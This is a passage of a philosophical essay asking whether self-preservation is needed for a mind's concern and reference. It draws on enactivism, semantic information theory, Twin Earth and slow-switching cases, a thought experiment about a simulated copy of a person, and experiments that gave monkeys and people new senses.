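Enactivism is the view, developed by Varela and others, that a mind exists in a creature's active dealings with its surroundings. Froese and Ziemke use it to set out two requirements for an agent to have a perspective of its own. One is constitutive autonomy, which a system has if it consists of interdependent processes that together produce and maintain it as a distinct whole. The system must also be precarious, meaning that it would fall apart if those processes stopped. A cell meets this requirement, but a robot does not, because its parts stay bolted together when it is switched off.

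Autonomy alone gives only a crude standard. Suppose a cell dies if its sugar level falls below 2 units or rises above 10. By this standard, a level of 3 is as good as 6, because the cell survives at both. A level of 1 isn't bad from the cell's point of view either, because the cell no longer exists by then.

The other requirement is adaptivity, an idea that Froese and Ziemke take from Di Paolo. An adaptive system registers when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before it reaches them. If the cell's sugar level drops from 6 to 4 and the cell starts swimming towards a richer patch, it is treating the drop as bad while it can still recover. Adaptivity means that things can go better or worse for the cell while it is alive.

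A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to be adaptive too. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had already proposed a definition of cognition that would include such machines. Their example was a robot on a table that had to keep moving and not fall off. They counted the robot as cognitive if it used its sensations to choose actions that satisfied both constraints.

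Froese and Ziemke object that an experimenter could add any constraint, such as requiring the robot to stay on one half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing would matter only to the experimenter.

This objection is good against arbitrary constraints but less convincing about the edge of the table. A fall would damage the robot whatever the experimenter had decided, so the robot has something to lose even though it didn't make itself. Froese and Ziemke would have to explain why damage matters to a thing only if the thing produces itself. They admit in a footnote that their claim about precarious existence doesn't follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They also don't claim that autonomy and adaptivity are sufficient for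 agency.

### Concern in the parts as well as the whole

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, begins with a machine that can recognise threatening dogs 99% of the time but can't do anything to avoid being bitten. He thinks it lacks something basic to intelligence. Similarly, a mouse that predicted exactly where a snake would strike next, and jumped to that spot every time, would soon die even though its predictions were perfect.

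Sims defines self-concern as a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. This tendency doesn't require beliefs or self-awareness. Sims argues that self-concern in living things requires three features, although these may not be enough to produce it.

The first feature is control over energy. An organism seeks out its own fuel and directs how its body uses that fuel, including to grow the parts it needs to find more. Robots that copy themselves don't yet do this, because people supply their components.

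Sims also thinks that the parts of a body that meet the world must carry information about both the world and the body. When a fingertip presses on something rough, the way the skin deforms depends on both the surface and the skin's own condition. Skin that is slow to spring back may be damaged. This may help explain why Sahil would prefer living sensors to video cameras. A scratch on a camera's lens also changes its picture, but the robot may be unable to tell a scratched lens from a dirty window. However, engineers can supply much of what Sims asks for here. He describes soft robots with strain-sensing fibres in a self-healing material, which let the control system detect damage. Better sensors therefore seem able to provide this part of self-concern.

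The remaining feature is harder to add to a robot. An animal's cells maintain themselves while contributing to organs, and organs do the same for the whole body, so the parts and the whole share what Sims calls a common fate. If all of a person's cells began competing for resources, each cell might still have self-concern, but the person would not. A robot's parts do not share a common fate. Sims suggests building robots that house bacteria in fuel cells. The bacteria would supply electricity, and the robot would keep them alive by staying near substances they can digest. He thinks the bacteria's self-concern might then give rise to self-concern in the whole system.

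Sims identifies these features by observing organisms, which is a good way to learn what self-concern requires in them but can't establish that every possible agent needs the same things. He seems aware of this, since he asks only that machines have processes that function similarly, and he leaves open whether an artificial metabolism would count.

### How much of what a creature knows does it need?

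Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, quantify the link between survival and meaning. They start from ordinary, or syntactic, information, which measures how closely a system's states correlate with those of its surroundings. They define semantic information as the part of this information that the system needs to continue existing.

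Their test is to break the correlation between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system still lasts as long. They imagine birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is. If someone moved each bird to a random forest, its memory would no longer match its surroundings, and it would be more likely to starve within a year. Rocks swapped between fields would crumble no faster than before. By this test, the birds have semantic information about their surroundings, and the rocks have very little.

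A hurricane is precarious because it lasts only as long as energy flows through it from warm sea to cold air. But if we moved it to another stretch of warm sea under cold air, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. It depends on its surroundings without needing information about them. On this account, precariousness is therefore not enough for meaning, which fits Froese and Ziemke's decision to require adaptivity as well.

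To do the calculation, we need a viability function, V, which measures how far the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of its entropy. Entropy measures how widely a system's probable states are spread out, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium. The value of the information is then

ΔV = V(with the real correlation) − V(with the correlation scrambled).

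This shows how much the information helps, but not which part of it helps. A creature might know which of two places contains food and also have 1,000 bits of information that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore scramble the correlation in many partial ways and look for the one that removes the most information while leaving viability unchanged. They call the information that remains semantic information.

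In the worked example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, numbered 1 to 5. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows where the food is. The agent moves towards the place where it remembers the food being, and eats as soon as it is in the same place as the food or next to it. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

Since there are five equally likely places, the agent has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. But it starts at place 3, so it can eat immediately if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, and it doesn't matter which. It needs to know only whether the food is at 1, at 5 or somewhere in the middle. These possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the information it needs is

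2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits are meaningless in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, because the agent would survive just as well without them.

If we scramble the agent's memory completely, it remembers a random place. It still eats whenever the food is in the middle three places. When the food is at 1, it eats only if it remembers 1 or 2, which has probability 0.4. When the food is at 5, it eats only if it remembers 4 or 5, which is equally likely. The food is at one of these two ends with probability 0.4, and the agent then misses it with probability 0.6, so it misses the food with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 overall, whereas with its real memory it never does.

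Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a similar measure for information that a system picks up over time, as a bacterium does when it senses sugar. They scramble the incoming information at each moment and see how viability changes. This makes precise the claim that sensors aren't enough. A new sensor can add any amount of syntactic information, but it adds semantic information only if the system would be less able to survive without it.

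However, the result depends on how we measure viability. A kitchen robot with a flat battery is almost as orderly as one with a full battery, so if viability is negative entropy, the robot's memory of where its charger is has almost no meaning. Its memory of where the stairs are might count for more, because a fall could break the robot into pieces. If we instead measure viability by the chance that the robot can still move, its memory of the charger's location becomes meaningful too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other measures and acknowledge that the scientist chooses which to use. They argue in reply that viability, unlike most goals a scientist might assign, applies to any physical system, and that nearly every other goal requires the system to go on existing. They also hope that someone can eventually derive the viability measure from the system's own dynamics.

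Their definition doesn't require a system to be alive, to have evolved or to have made itself. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* points out that it could apply to non-living synthetic cells, provided they operate out of equilibrium. A robot could also have semantic information, so this formal version of the argument supports a sharp division between organisms and machines less than Froese and Ziemke's does.

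### Does survival settle what a state is about?

Even if a creature needs information to survive, we can still ask what its states refer to. Suppose the agent in the row of five places remembers that the food is at 2. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define this memory's content as the probabilities of different surroundings that remain once the meaningless information is removed. The memory of place 2 then means only that the food is at 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. A memory of place 4 has the same content, although the agent would walk in the opposite direction.

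The same definition doesn't separate things that always occur together. If a bird hides all its food beside white stones, its memory correlates with both the food and the stones. The bird needs the food but not the stones, which is a reason to think the memory is about food. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the content as a set of probabilities for whole situations, and every one of those situations contains a stone. Their definition would need a further rule to make the memory about food alone.

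The account of error is also incomplete. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system can misrepresent the world when its information makes it less likely to survive. One example is a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and then swims the other way. But this bacterium may be detecting the food correctly and responding badly. A standard based only on survival doesn't distinguish a false reading from a bad response to a true one. An account of reference needs to, because only the false reading is wrong about the world.

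Things that don't affect survival are a bigger problem. An astronomer can have accurate beliefs about a galaxy that will never affect how long she lives. By the survival test these beliefs contain no semantic information, yet they are clearly about the galaxy. In *Questioning Computationalism*, the computationalist's opponent tries to explain how care can reach so far by comparing it to vectors. Two basis vectors can be combined to reach any point on a plane, however distant, but no point outside it. In the same way, people's basic stakes might combine so that they come to care about Jupiter. The computationalist objects that the opponent has no way to predict what an agent's basic stakes will let it reach. This objection seems right, because the comparison doesn't explain how the stakes combine, or why the result is concern with Jupiter rather than with a point of light in the sky.

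Enactivists may not accept this way of putting the question. Froese and Ziemke reject the view that thoughts are about things because something inside the creature matches an independent reality. They think aboutness comes from the significance that a creature's precarious activity gives to what it encounters. Their theory addresses why sugar matters to a bacterium. It doesn't explain why the word "cup" applies to cups and not to photographs of cups, so it can't by itself show that a machine's word fails to refer.

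People can also act against their own survival, and Sims considers the objection that someone might plan a suicide intelligently. He replies that intelligent behaviour need only be of a kind that could respond to the creature's long-term needs, even if on a particular occasion it does not. This answers the objection, but it leaves only a loose connection between survival and individual thoughts. For example, a person who no longer wants to live can still mean a cup when they ask for one.

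### Could an engineer supply the standard?

A smoke alarm that sounds when someone burns toast has made a mistake, because its purpose is to detect fires. Its manufacturer set that purpose, and the alarm has no stake in it. If meaning only requires that a state can be right or wrong, designed purposes could be enough. Teleosemantics, which ties a state's reference to what selection or training shaped the state to track, offers such a standard of correctness without requiring self-preservation.

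In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask separately whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria it uses are its own. They think neither is true in supervised learning, where people supply the right answers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can evaluate what it does over time, including the delayed results of its actions, but somebody else has chosen the reward. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers the second question still open for the field. He and Rafiee also ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest it could mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

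An engineer could reply that animals don't choose their standards either. Evolution made hunger unpleasant for mice, just as a programmer might make a robot seek its charger. Enactivists answer that where a standard came from matters less than what maintains it now. A mouse's own activity keeps it alive, whereas a smoke alarm would continue to exist even if it stopped detecting smoke.

This difference is real, but it bears on whether fires matter to the alarm. The alarm can be wrong about a fire without being harmed by its mistake. It may not represent fire in any rich sense, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask what uses its signal. But what is missing could be a system that uses the signal, and that system wouldn't have to be trying to survive. The argument from survival is therefore better support for the claim that machines don't care about anything than for the claim that their states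 don't refer to anything.

### Why this difference?

A reader of *Questioning Computationalism* criticised the opponent's appeal to living cells as "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possible explanation before there is evidence to favour it over the others. Living things are wet, evolved, grow from single cells and spend years learning from their parents. Any of these could be what machines lack, and so could something much less biological, such as a better way of learning.

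Among the predecessors Froese and Ziemke cite, Jonas emphasised metabolism, while the biologist Jakob von Uexküll emphasised how organisms grow. A watchmaker assembles a watch from finished parts, whereas a newt develops its organs outwards from a single cell. Froese and Ziemke think these views converge on the claim that an organism produces itself. They may be right, but a robot could in principle repair itself without having grown in this way, and we would then have to decide whether self-repair or growth mattered.

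Demski begins his essay with a well-known example, Daniel Dennett's apparent shift toward thinking that life matters to mind. Dennett had spent most of his career defending a broadly computational view. Late in life, he reviewed *Incomplete Nature* (2011), in which the anthropologist Terrence Deacon tries to explain how purposes could arise from physical processes that keep themselves going. Dennett divided thinkers about the mind into an "Enlightenment" camp, where he had spent most of his life, and a "Romantic" camp that included Deacon. By Demski's account, Deacon at least partly won him over.

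In a talk the same year, Dennett compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because every transistor gets power however useful it has been, and a brain to a capitalist economy, because neurons have to work for their food. He suggested that this competition might be essential to intelligence. This baffled Demski, because programmers have simulated competition in software for decades with genetic algorithms, which let the best candidate solutions survive and reproduce. Demski also doubts that the comparison is literally true, because neurons receive a baseline supply of energy and don't seem to die just because they are idle. The idea may not have come from Deacon. Demski found it in a 2008 essay by Dennett, and Dennett said that Deacon had expressed more clearly what he had been trying to say for years.

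Dennett's change of mind is therefore weak evidence for the argument from survival. His economic comparison concerns what makes a system intelligent, and it doesn't explain why a neuron's need for food would help a thought refer to a cup. The four-step argument better answers the charge of privileging a hypothesis, because it gives a reason to single out self-preservation, which is that self-preservation creates a standard of success. To test the argument, researchers would have to give some machines needs and compare them with otherwise similar machines that have none. A few robot experiments have tried to do this.

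### The argument from subatomic sensing

Sahil argues that instruments for observing subatomic particles haven't changed what people want to preserve. This argument is about creatures that already have self-concern, and Demski objected that it doesn't generalise to other agents. Sahil's reply in *Questioning Computationalism* appeals to qualia and friendship, but also relies on a more general principle.

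The principle is a line from the science fiction writer Greg Egan, "it all adds up to normality". Physicists have discovered strange things about what people are made of, but people still care about basically the same things as before. Sahil expects that any agent will likewise fit new information into what it already cares about, except in rare cases that he compares to friendship.

If Sahil's principle is true, it limits what sensors can do, but it doesn't show that machines have no concerns for new information to fit into. It may even support Demski's view. If training had somehow given a robot a concern for its own motors, the principle implies that this concern should survive the addition of new sensors, and the robot might use them to look after its motors better.

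The example also has a simpler explanation, which is that people don't try to preserve their particular electrons because nothing about their lives depends on which ones they have. People care a great deal about subatomic events that do affect them. Workers in nuclear plants wear dosimeters, which measure radiation that no human sense can detect, and they leave an area when the reading is too high. The dosimeter leads them to protect themselves from something they would otherwise ignore, without giving them a new reason to live.

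Sahil could reply that these workers care about their health, and about radiation only as a threat to it. He accepts that someone with an electron microscope could care about a single atom for five minutes, but he thinks this exception supports the general rule. He also thinks that things an agent doesn't value for their own sake tend to decay through neglect, though not everything needs to be valued this way. Demski thinks it matters little whether an agent values something for its own sake, as long as it cares with the same intensity.

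Demski seems to be right about the dosimeter, since a worker who wants to avoid cancer has enough motivation to watch the reading. But she already wanted to avoid cancer before she had the instrument. The example shows that a sensor can extend an existing concern to something new, and it leaves open how a machine with no concerns could get its first one.

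## Does copying a person into a computer cut their references?

A woman lies in bed trying to get comfortable. She kicks off a blanket, opens the window a little and turns down the heater. Without her noticing, an alien superintelligence scans her, her room and perhaps the whole Earth, down to the last molecule, and starts a perfect simulation of them on its computer. Her copy now lies in a simulated bed, still adjusting simulated blankets.

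The alien computer has to stay within a certain temperature range. If it overheats, it will stop working, and so will the copy. The copy wants to go on living as much as the woman does, but nothing it does with its blankets or window will cool the computer, and it doesn't know the computer exists.

This is Sahil's thought experiment, as Demski tells it in *Questioning Computationalism*. Sahil concludes that the copy's thoughts about temperature are about simulated temperature. The simulation preserved the woman's computation exactly, yet the copy no longer cares about what keeps it alive. Computation is a powerful idea partly because the same computation can run on many kinds of hardware, but he thinks this makes the idea a poor tool for understanding how a mind looks after its own hardware.

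He disputes an argument that *What, if not agency?* sets out in three steps. First, a person's beliefs and desires depend only on the computation their brain runs. Second, a computer could run that computation. Therefore, a computer could have the same beliefs and desires. If the copy's thought "my bed is too warm" is about a different bed, the copy doesn't have the same belief as the woman, and the first step is false.

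Not every computationalist accepts that step. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers asked which properties of a system survive any change that keeps the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Flying doesn't, because a plane on the ground can have the same internal pattern as one in the air. Digestion doesn't either, because metal parts with the same pattern wouldn't break down food. Chalmers argued that most mental properties do survive, but not those that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge and, on some accounts, the content of beliefs.

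The sleeper is therefore a counterexample to a claim that Chalmers had already declined to make. The example is still useful because the alien computer is an unusual environment, one that the copy depends on completely but never encounters as an object. The example shows that a mind moved to new hardware doesn't automatically gain thoughts about that hardware or concern for it. The argument grants that the copy has a mind, so it doesn't depend on claims like Lerchner's (2026) in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that AI can simulate consciousness but not have it.

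### Which temperature is the copy thinking about?

Sahil assumes that the copy's thoughts immediately start referring to simulated temperature. Philosophers have studied similar cases for decades, and they usually hold that reference changes more slowly.

The discussion began with Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Putnam argued that when Oscar, who lives on Earth, says "water", he refers to H₂O, while his double on Twin Earth refers to XYZ, even if neither knows any chemistry and nothing inside them explains the difference.

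Putnam later considered a brain that has always been in a vat, where a computer gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. He argued that nobody can refer to trees without some causal contact with trees, or with things that could be used to describe them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, even philosophers such as Searle, who think meaning depends on what is in the head, appear to accept this condition. The brain has never had such contact, so its word "tree" can't refer to trees. Putnam suggested it might refer to trees in the image, or to the features of the program that produce them.

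The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains an odd consequence of this. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its words mean something like "I am a brain in a vat in the image". That is false, because in the simulation it is a person with a body. So the brain can't truthfully describe its situation in those words.

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers concludes that someone who had always lived in a simulation would be mostly right about their world. If they think they are walking in the sun, we might object that they are alone in a dark room. Chalmers replies that the brain is in a dark room, but the person need not be. He argues that the truth of the belief depends on what the mind's inputs and outputs connect it to, and that the mind's immediate surroundings may be irrelevant. By this reasoning, the simulated person would be right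 to say "I'm warm", whatever the temperature of the processor.

But the sleeper's copy hasn't always lived in a simulation, or at least its memories come from a life outside one. Chalmers (2024) explains in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that he limits his main claims about simulation to lifelong cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Putnam's argument doesn't rule out that someone put your brain in a vat last night.

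A closer comparison is "slow switching", which Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian discussed in the late 1980s. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. When he asks for water the next morning, his word still refers to H₂O, so he is mistaken about what is in his glass. After he has used the word around XYZ for long enough, it comes to refer to XYZ. He doesn't notice the change and couldn't detect it by reflection alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, the usual view is that a quick switch doesn't change what thoughts are about.

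If the copy is like Oscar, its word "temperature" still refers to real temperature on the first night. Oscar made the journey himself, while the copy has never been near a real blanket, but the scan connects its words causally to the woman's, much as a borrowed name connects a speaker to someone they have never met. The alien computer has a real temperature, so if the message "The computer running you is overheating" appeared, the copy would already have the concepts to understand it. But it has no reason to think about that computer.

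Oscar's switch has no clear end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* discusses the work of Jane Heal, who points out that in the first few days, someone asked what they meant by "water" would give a mixture of examples, such as last week's bath and the glass in front of them. She thinks the switch happens when remembered samples from the new place become the standard for what counts as water. Philosophers also disagree about whether Oscar loses his old concept or gains a second one that he can't tell apart from it.

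Heal uses an example to show how hard this is to settle. Oscar says that he now drinks only water but used to drink it with gin. He is comparing two periods, so "water" should mean the same thing throughout. We could start from what he drinks now and conclude that both uses refer to XYZ, or start from his memory and conclude that both refer to H₂O. Neither argument clearly takes priority.

Peter Ludlow argued that a shift can be useful even when it changes what a person's memories are about. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, he is better off if he now believes that they can drown in XYZ. Similarly, the copy benefits if its old knowledge about cold comes to apply to simulated cold, which can kill its simulated body.

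But a shift of this kind won't make the copy's words refer to the processor. Reference shifts towards what an agent deals with, which isn't always what the agent needs to survive. Oscar's word comes to refer to XYZ because he drinks it, washes in it and talks about it. The copy does none of this with the alien computer, so the longer it stays in the simulation, the more firmly its word "temperature" will refer to simulated temperature.

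### Can the copy still look after itself?

One commenter on *Questioning Computationalism* argued that the copy has lost nothing relevant. If the simulation is accurate down to the atom, simulated temperature does everything for the copy that real temperature did for the woman. When its simulated body is cold, the copy feels cold and pulls up the blankets, and it will die within the simulation if it gets too cold, so the commenter concluded that it has a working survival drive. Another reader agreed and said the original argument had been refuted.

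The commenter is right that the copy has the same drive as the woman and that the drive still protects something. But the copy can now die in two ways, through its simulated body or through the processor that runs it. Suppose its simulated room stays at a comfortable 20 °C while the processor overheats. The copy will feel comfortable and do nothing until it ceases to exist. When the woman kept her body at the right temperature, she also kept her brain at the right temperature, but keeping the copy's simulated body comfortable does nothing to protect the processor.

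That is a real loss, though "cut" may be misleading, since the woman never had any thoughts about the alien computer. People depend on many things they can't sense. If the woman's boiler leaked carbon monoxide, she too might feel comfortable until she passed out, and nobody would say that her references had failed. Sahil could answer that the gas gets past a few of her defences, while the copy's shivering, sweating, hunger and pain all protect a simulated body, not the machine. The copy is much worse off than the woman, but its problem still looks like ignorance of a danger.

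If the copy doesn't know that it is in a computer, Demski says, "you can just tell sim-me!" He says that its concept of brain temperature would then split into simulated brain temperature and processor temperature. The copy would use the first to decide how warm it wanted its bedroom, and the second to decide how warm the room containing the computer should be. It might also work out what had happened by itself, unless the deception was perfect.

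Before the split, Sahil says, a person running on silicon would give absurd answers about what temperature their brain should have. The copy would presumably say 37 °C, which is right for its simulated brain, but the alien computer might work best at 5 °C or 500 °C. Demski takes the fact that we can correct the copy as evidence that its reference was never entirely broken. That doesn't follow, because we can also tell people about things they have never thought of. A better reason to agree with him is that the copy can already refer to the computer by description. The woman could think of her brain as the thing inside her skull or as whatever does her thinking. For the copy, the first description picks out a simulated organ and the second picks out the alien computer. Correcting the copy tells it what fits the second description.

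The copy also still wants to live, and that concern can extend to a danger it can't feel, just as a nuclear worker's can extend to radiation measured by a dosimeter. The copy therefore doesn't need a new concern, which supports Demski's view that the repair could be fairly easy.

Sahil agrees that the copy could become integrated with its new hardware, but expects this to be harder than Demski does. He predicts that a simulated Demski would have trouble engaging with the outside world even if it had some contact with it. The thought experiment gives no evidence about how hard integration would be. An anonymous reader of the draft thought temperature was too easy an example, and suggested a person who learns they are made of atoms and decides they care about the pattern, not the particular atoms. A copy that thought this way might not mind losing the alien computer if another one took over,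 but it would still have a reason to keep the first one cool until then.

Another commenter objected that people already reason about being in simulations. He thinks many copies of him probably are in simulations, and that they defend themselves by considering who might be running them and why, and by trying to be helpful or interesting to those people. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* also reasons this way, arguing that if most copies of us are in short-lived simulations, our near-term good deeds are repeated many times, which makes helping people now more important compared with trying to shape the far future.

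If Putnam is right, copies that have always been simulated can't refer to the real computer running them just by using the word "computer", since they learned that word from simulated ones. They might still succeed with a description such as "whatever is running me", because that machine affects them. So this reply shows that an agent can think about its hardware, and act on those thoughts, for example by trying to be interesting, without any sensor on it. But the copy wouldn't learn anything about the machine's condition this way, such as whether a fan has failed.

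A sensor could provide that information. Suppose the aliens put a thermometer on the processor and display its reading at the edge of the copy's vision. The copy wakes up and sees the number 71, and later 74. The number doesn't correspond to anything in the bedroom, and nothing the copy does with the blankets or window affects it. Someone has to explain what the number measures and give the copy a way to control the cooling. The copy already wants to stay alive, so it can then use the reading and the cooling to do so.

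The same display would do much less for the kitchen robot, which has no such wish. It could understand the reading, control its own fan and still let its processor burn out. One commenter on *What, if not agency?* suggested giving an AI system signals about its processor temperature and battery health, but combined them with training objectives that made those things matter. Any motive has to come from those objectives, since the sensor supplies only the signals, whereas the copy gets its motive from the woman.

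The aliens could also use the copy's existing feelings. They could make it feel hot whenever the processor is hot, and start a fan whenever it throws off a blanket. Its old habits would then cool the computer without it being told to do so. Because the copy would now be saying "I'm hot" in response to the processor and acting on it, slow switching might also make those words come to refer to the processor. But if the copy no longer felt the temperature of its simulated body, it might freeze to death in the simulation, so it would need both kinds of feeling and some way to tell them apart.

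### Replacing neurons one at a time

Demski applies the same analysis to an older thought experiment, which he credits to Glymour and Pylyshyn. Engineers invent a tiny computer that does the work of a single neuron, and surgeons replace a patient's neurons with these computers one by one. Replacing one neuron seems to make no difference to the patient's awareness. If replacing all of them would end awareness, as Searle's view seems to imply, it must fade during the operation or stop suddenly. Critics of Searle say there is no plausible point at which this would happen.

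Chalmers developed a version of this argument in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. If neurons and chips produce different experiences, then somewhere in the series two brains must differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences, such as seeing bright red and bright blue. Chalmers imagines installing the chip circuit from one brain beside the matching neurons in the other, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the patient's experience from red to blue and back. Yet the patient could never notice or mention the change, because the pattern of cause and effect would stay the same. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experiences don't differ.

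Demski asks what happens when the patient falls ill. The devices may need different care from neurons, and doctors who don't know about them might put him in an MRI scanner, which could damage the devices. The patient may think his brain needs only food and oxygen, when it now also needs a power supply.

This patient is in a better position than the sleeper's copy because he still lives in the same world. His words "bed", "water" and "temperature" refer to what they always did. His phrase "my brain" also seems to refer to what is inside his skull, so his belief that his brain can safely go into a scanner has been false since the operation.

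Demski sees a dilemma here for computationalists. If nobody tells the patient, he won't know how to look after his new brain. If somebody tells him, he will think things he wouldn't have thought with his old one, so the devices no longer reproduce what his neurons would have done.

Engineers might avoid the dilemma by building devices with the same needs as neurons. The devices would have to run on sugar and oxygen from the blood, rewire themselves as neurons do and tolerate the same scans and drugs. The patient's old habits would then protect the devices, and nobody would have to tell him anything. But Demski thinks this would take tremendous technological advances. He compares it to emulating an old video game console, which takes a much more powerful machine than the console. Building such devices would also give up much of the freedom to use different hardware that made the computational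 view attractive.

Computationalists can also answer the dilemma more directly. Suppose the patient has a twin with an identical brain, which the surgeons left alone, and a doctor tells both men that their neurons are now chips. Because both hear and believe this, their brains still run the same computation. But the belief is true only of the patient, who now knows to stay out of the scanner, while his twin may refuse a scan he needs. If the doctor tells neither of them, only the twin has true beliefs about his brain. No single set of beliefs is true of both brains, so running the right computation can't guarantee that a person knows how to take care of the brain that runs it. This difference in what the two men know about their brains, though, gives no reason to think that the patient lost consciousness during the operation.

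## What happens when people and animals gain or lose a sense?

In his notes to *Questioning Computationalism*, Sahil uses new colours to explain why he expects machines to have trouble connecting with the world. He distinguishes repairing someone's colour blindness from giving them colours that nobody can imagine. He also compares coming to care about something unfamiliar to gaining a new sense, rather than mapping new signals onto an old one. Demski reads Sahil as arguing that people hardly ever gain a new colour, and that extending what a language model can refer to will be just as hard.

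Demski replies that people have greatly extended what they can observe without gaining the ability to see new colours. Telescopes, microscopes and thermometers translate things people can't sense into things they can. He adds that no species advances rapidly when it gains a new colour, but that humans did when they learned to map invisible light onto colours they could already see.

Sahil's answer depends on "span", the range of things an agent can reach by combining what it already has. In the dialogue, the computationalist says he can just look into a microscope, and his opponent replies that this only shows microscopic things were already within his span. Demski complained that, on this definition, the mere possibility of a telescope puts Jupiter's moons within human span. He later regretted the comment, saying he had argued too far from how reference works. But the complaint seems fair,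 and it strengthens the computationalist's objection that his opponent can't predict what an agent will be able to reach.

Biologists can't settle what "span" means, but they have given animals and people new signals and measured how well they used them.

### Two monkeys and a missing pigment

People with normal colour vision have three kinds of cone cell in the retina, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. Some female squirrel monkeys also have all three, but males lack the long-wavelength pigment and are red-green colour blind from birth. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues gave adult monkeys the missing pigment (*Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, 2009).

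They first trained two monkeys to find and touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones on a screen, rewarding them with juice. Over more than a year of testing, the monkeys easily found blues and yellows, but always failed with a certain blue-green and red-violet, which they couldn't tell from grey. The researchers then injected a virus carrying the human gene for the pigment under each retina. They estimated that between 15% and 36% of the medium-wavelength cones began to make the pigment.

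About 20 weeks later, both monkeys started finding the blue-green and red-violet patches. They could also tell the two colours from each other. They needed stronger colours than a female with natural three-colour vision did. The improvement had lasted more than two years when the researchers published their results.

Many scientists had expected this to fail because, in classic experiments, animals that could not use one eye while young never recovered its sight. That suggested an adult brain could not use an input it had never had. But the monkeys improved around the time the new pigment became plentiful, so Mancuso and colleagues concluded that the monkeys' brains had not needed rewiring. They suggested that the new signal used circuits that already compared signals from short- and medium-wavelength cones. Once some of the medium-wavelength cones responded to redder light, these circuits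 would have split into two kinds with different sensitivities.

The result comes from only two monkeys, but each had failed the task for a year before the treatment. Practice and surgery alone don't seem to explain the change. A monkey given a weaker version of the treatment, which did not measurably change how its retina responded to light, was no better at the task a year later.

This result supports Demski, who had questioned whether adding a colour is hard. Getting the pigment into the cones was difficult, but the brain seems to have used it with little trouble. Sahil could call this a repair, since some females of the species can tell red from green and the males may have inherited suitable circuits. The distinction was still new to these two males. Mancuso and colleagues could not tell whether the monkeys had new sensations of red and green or only new abilities. The monkeys also had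 a reason to tell the colours apart before they were able to, because touching the right patch had always earned them juice.

The treatment has not yet reached people. According to a 2024 review, *Dyschromatopsia*, doctors still had no effective treatment for red-green colour blindness.

### A colour that no ordinary light produces

Any ordinary light that stimulates a person's medium-wavelength cones also stimulates other cones, because they respond to overlapping wavelengths. The brain therefore never receives a signal from medium-wavelength cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce such a signal by aiming tiny pulses of laser light at individual cones.

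Fong and colleagues mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each of five people, three of whom were co-authors of the study, and tracked the eye's constant small movements so that the laser pulses would land on the right cells. The subjects saw a small square of colour slightly to one side of where they were looking. When the laser targeted only medium-wavelength cones, they described a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen, which the researchers named "olo".

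The subjects then tried to match olo with ordinary light. Even light of a single wavelength, the purest kind, didn't match until they diluted olo with white. As a check, the researchers sometimes moved each pulse two cones away from its target, and the square then took on the laser's natural colour. Subjects could also tell which way a red line pointed on an olo background, but could only guess when the pulses missed their targets.

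Fong and colleagues estimated that only a third of the light the cones captured went to the intended cells, so the new signal was less pure than it could have been. Even so, nobody had to spend weeks learning to see olo.

Olo illustrates what "span" could mean if we take the comparison with vectors literally. The three kinds of cone give the brain three independent signals, and ordinary light produces only some combinations of them. The laser produced a combination outside that set, but still from the same three signals. The monkeys, in contrast, went from two independent signals to three. If gaining a dimension were the hard step, their treatment should have worked much less well than it did.

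A robot may not have anything like the monkeys' colour circuits. Both experiments fed signals into visual systems that evolved to compare the outputs of neighbouring cones, so they show that a brain can easily use an input similar to those it already handles. They are weaker evidence about a sensor whose readings the existing system has no obvious way to use.

### Learning to feel north

Humans have no reliable natural sense of the Earth's magnetic field, but they can wear a belt that vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces north. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) asked nine people to wear one during their waking hours for seven weeks. The nine wearers also trained by exploring outdoors for about an hour and a half a day. Five other people did the same training without a belt.

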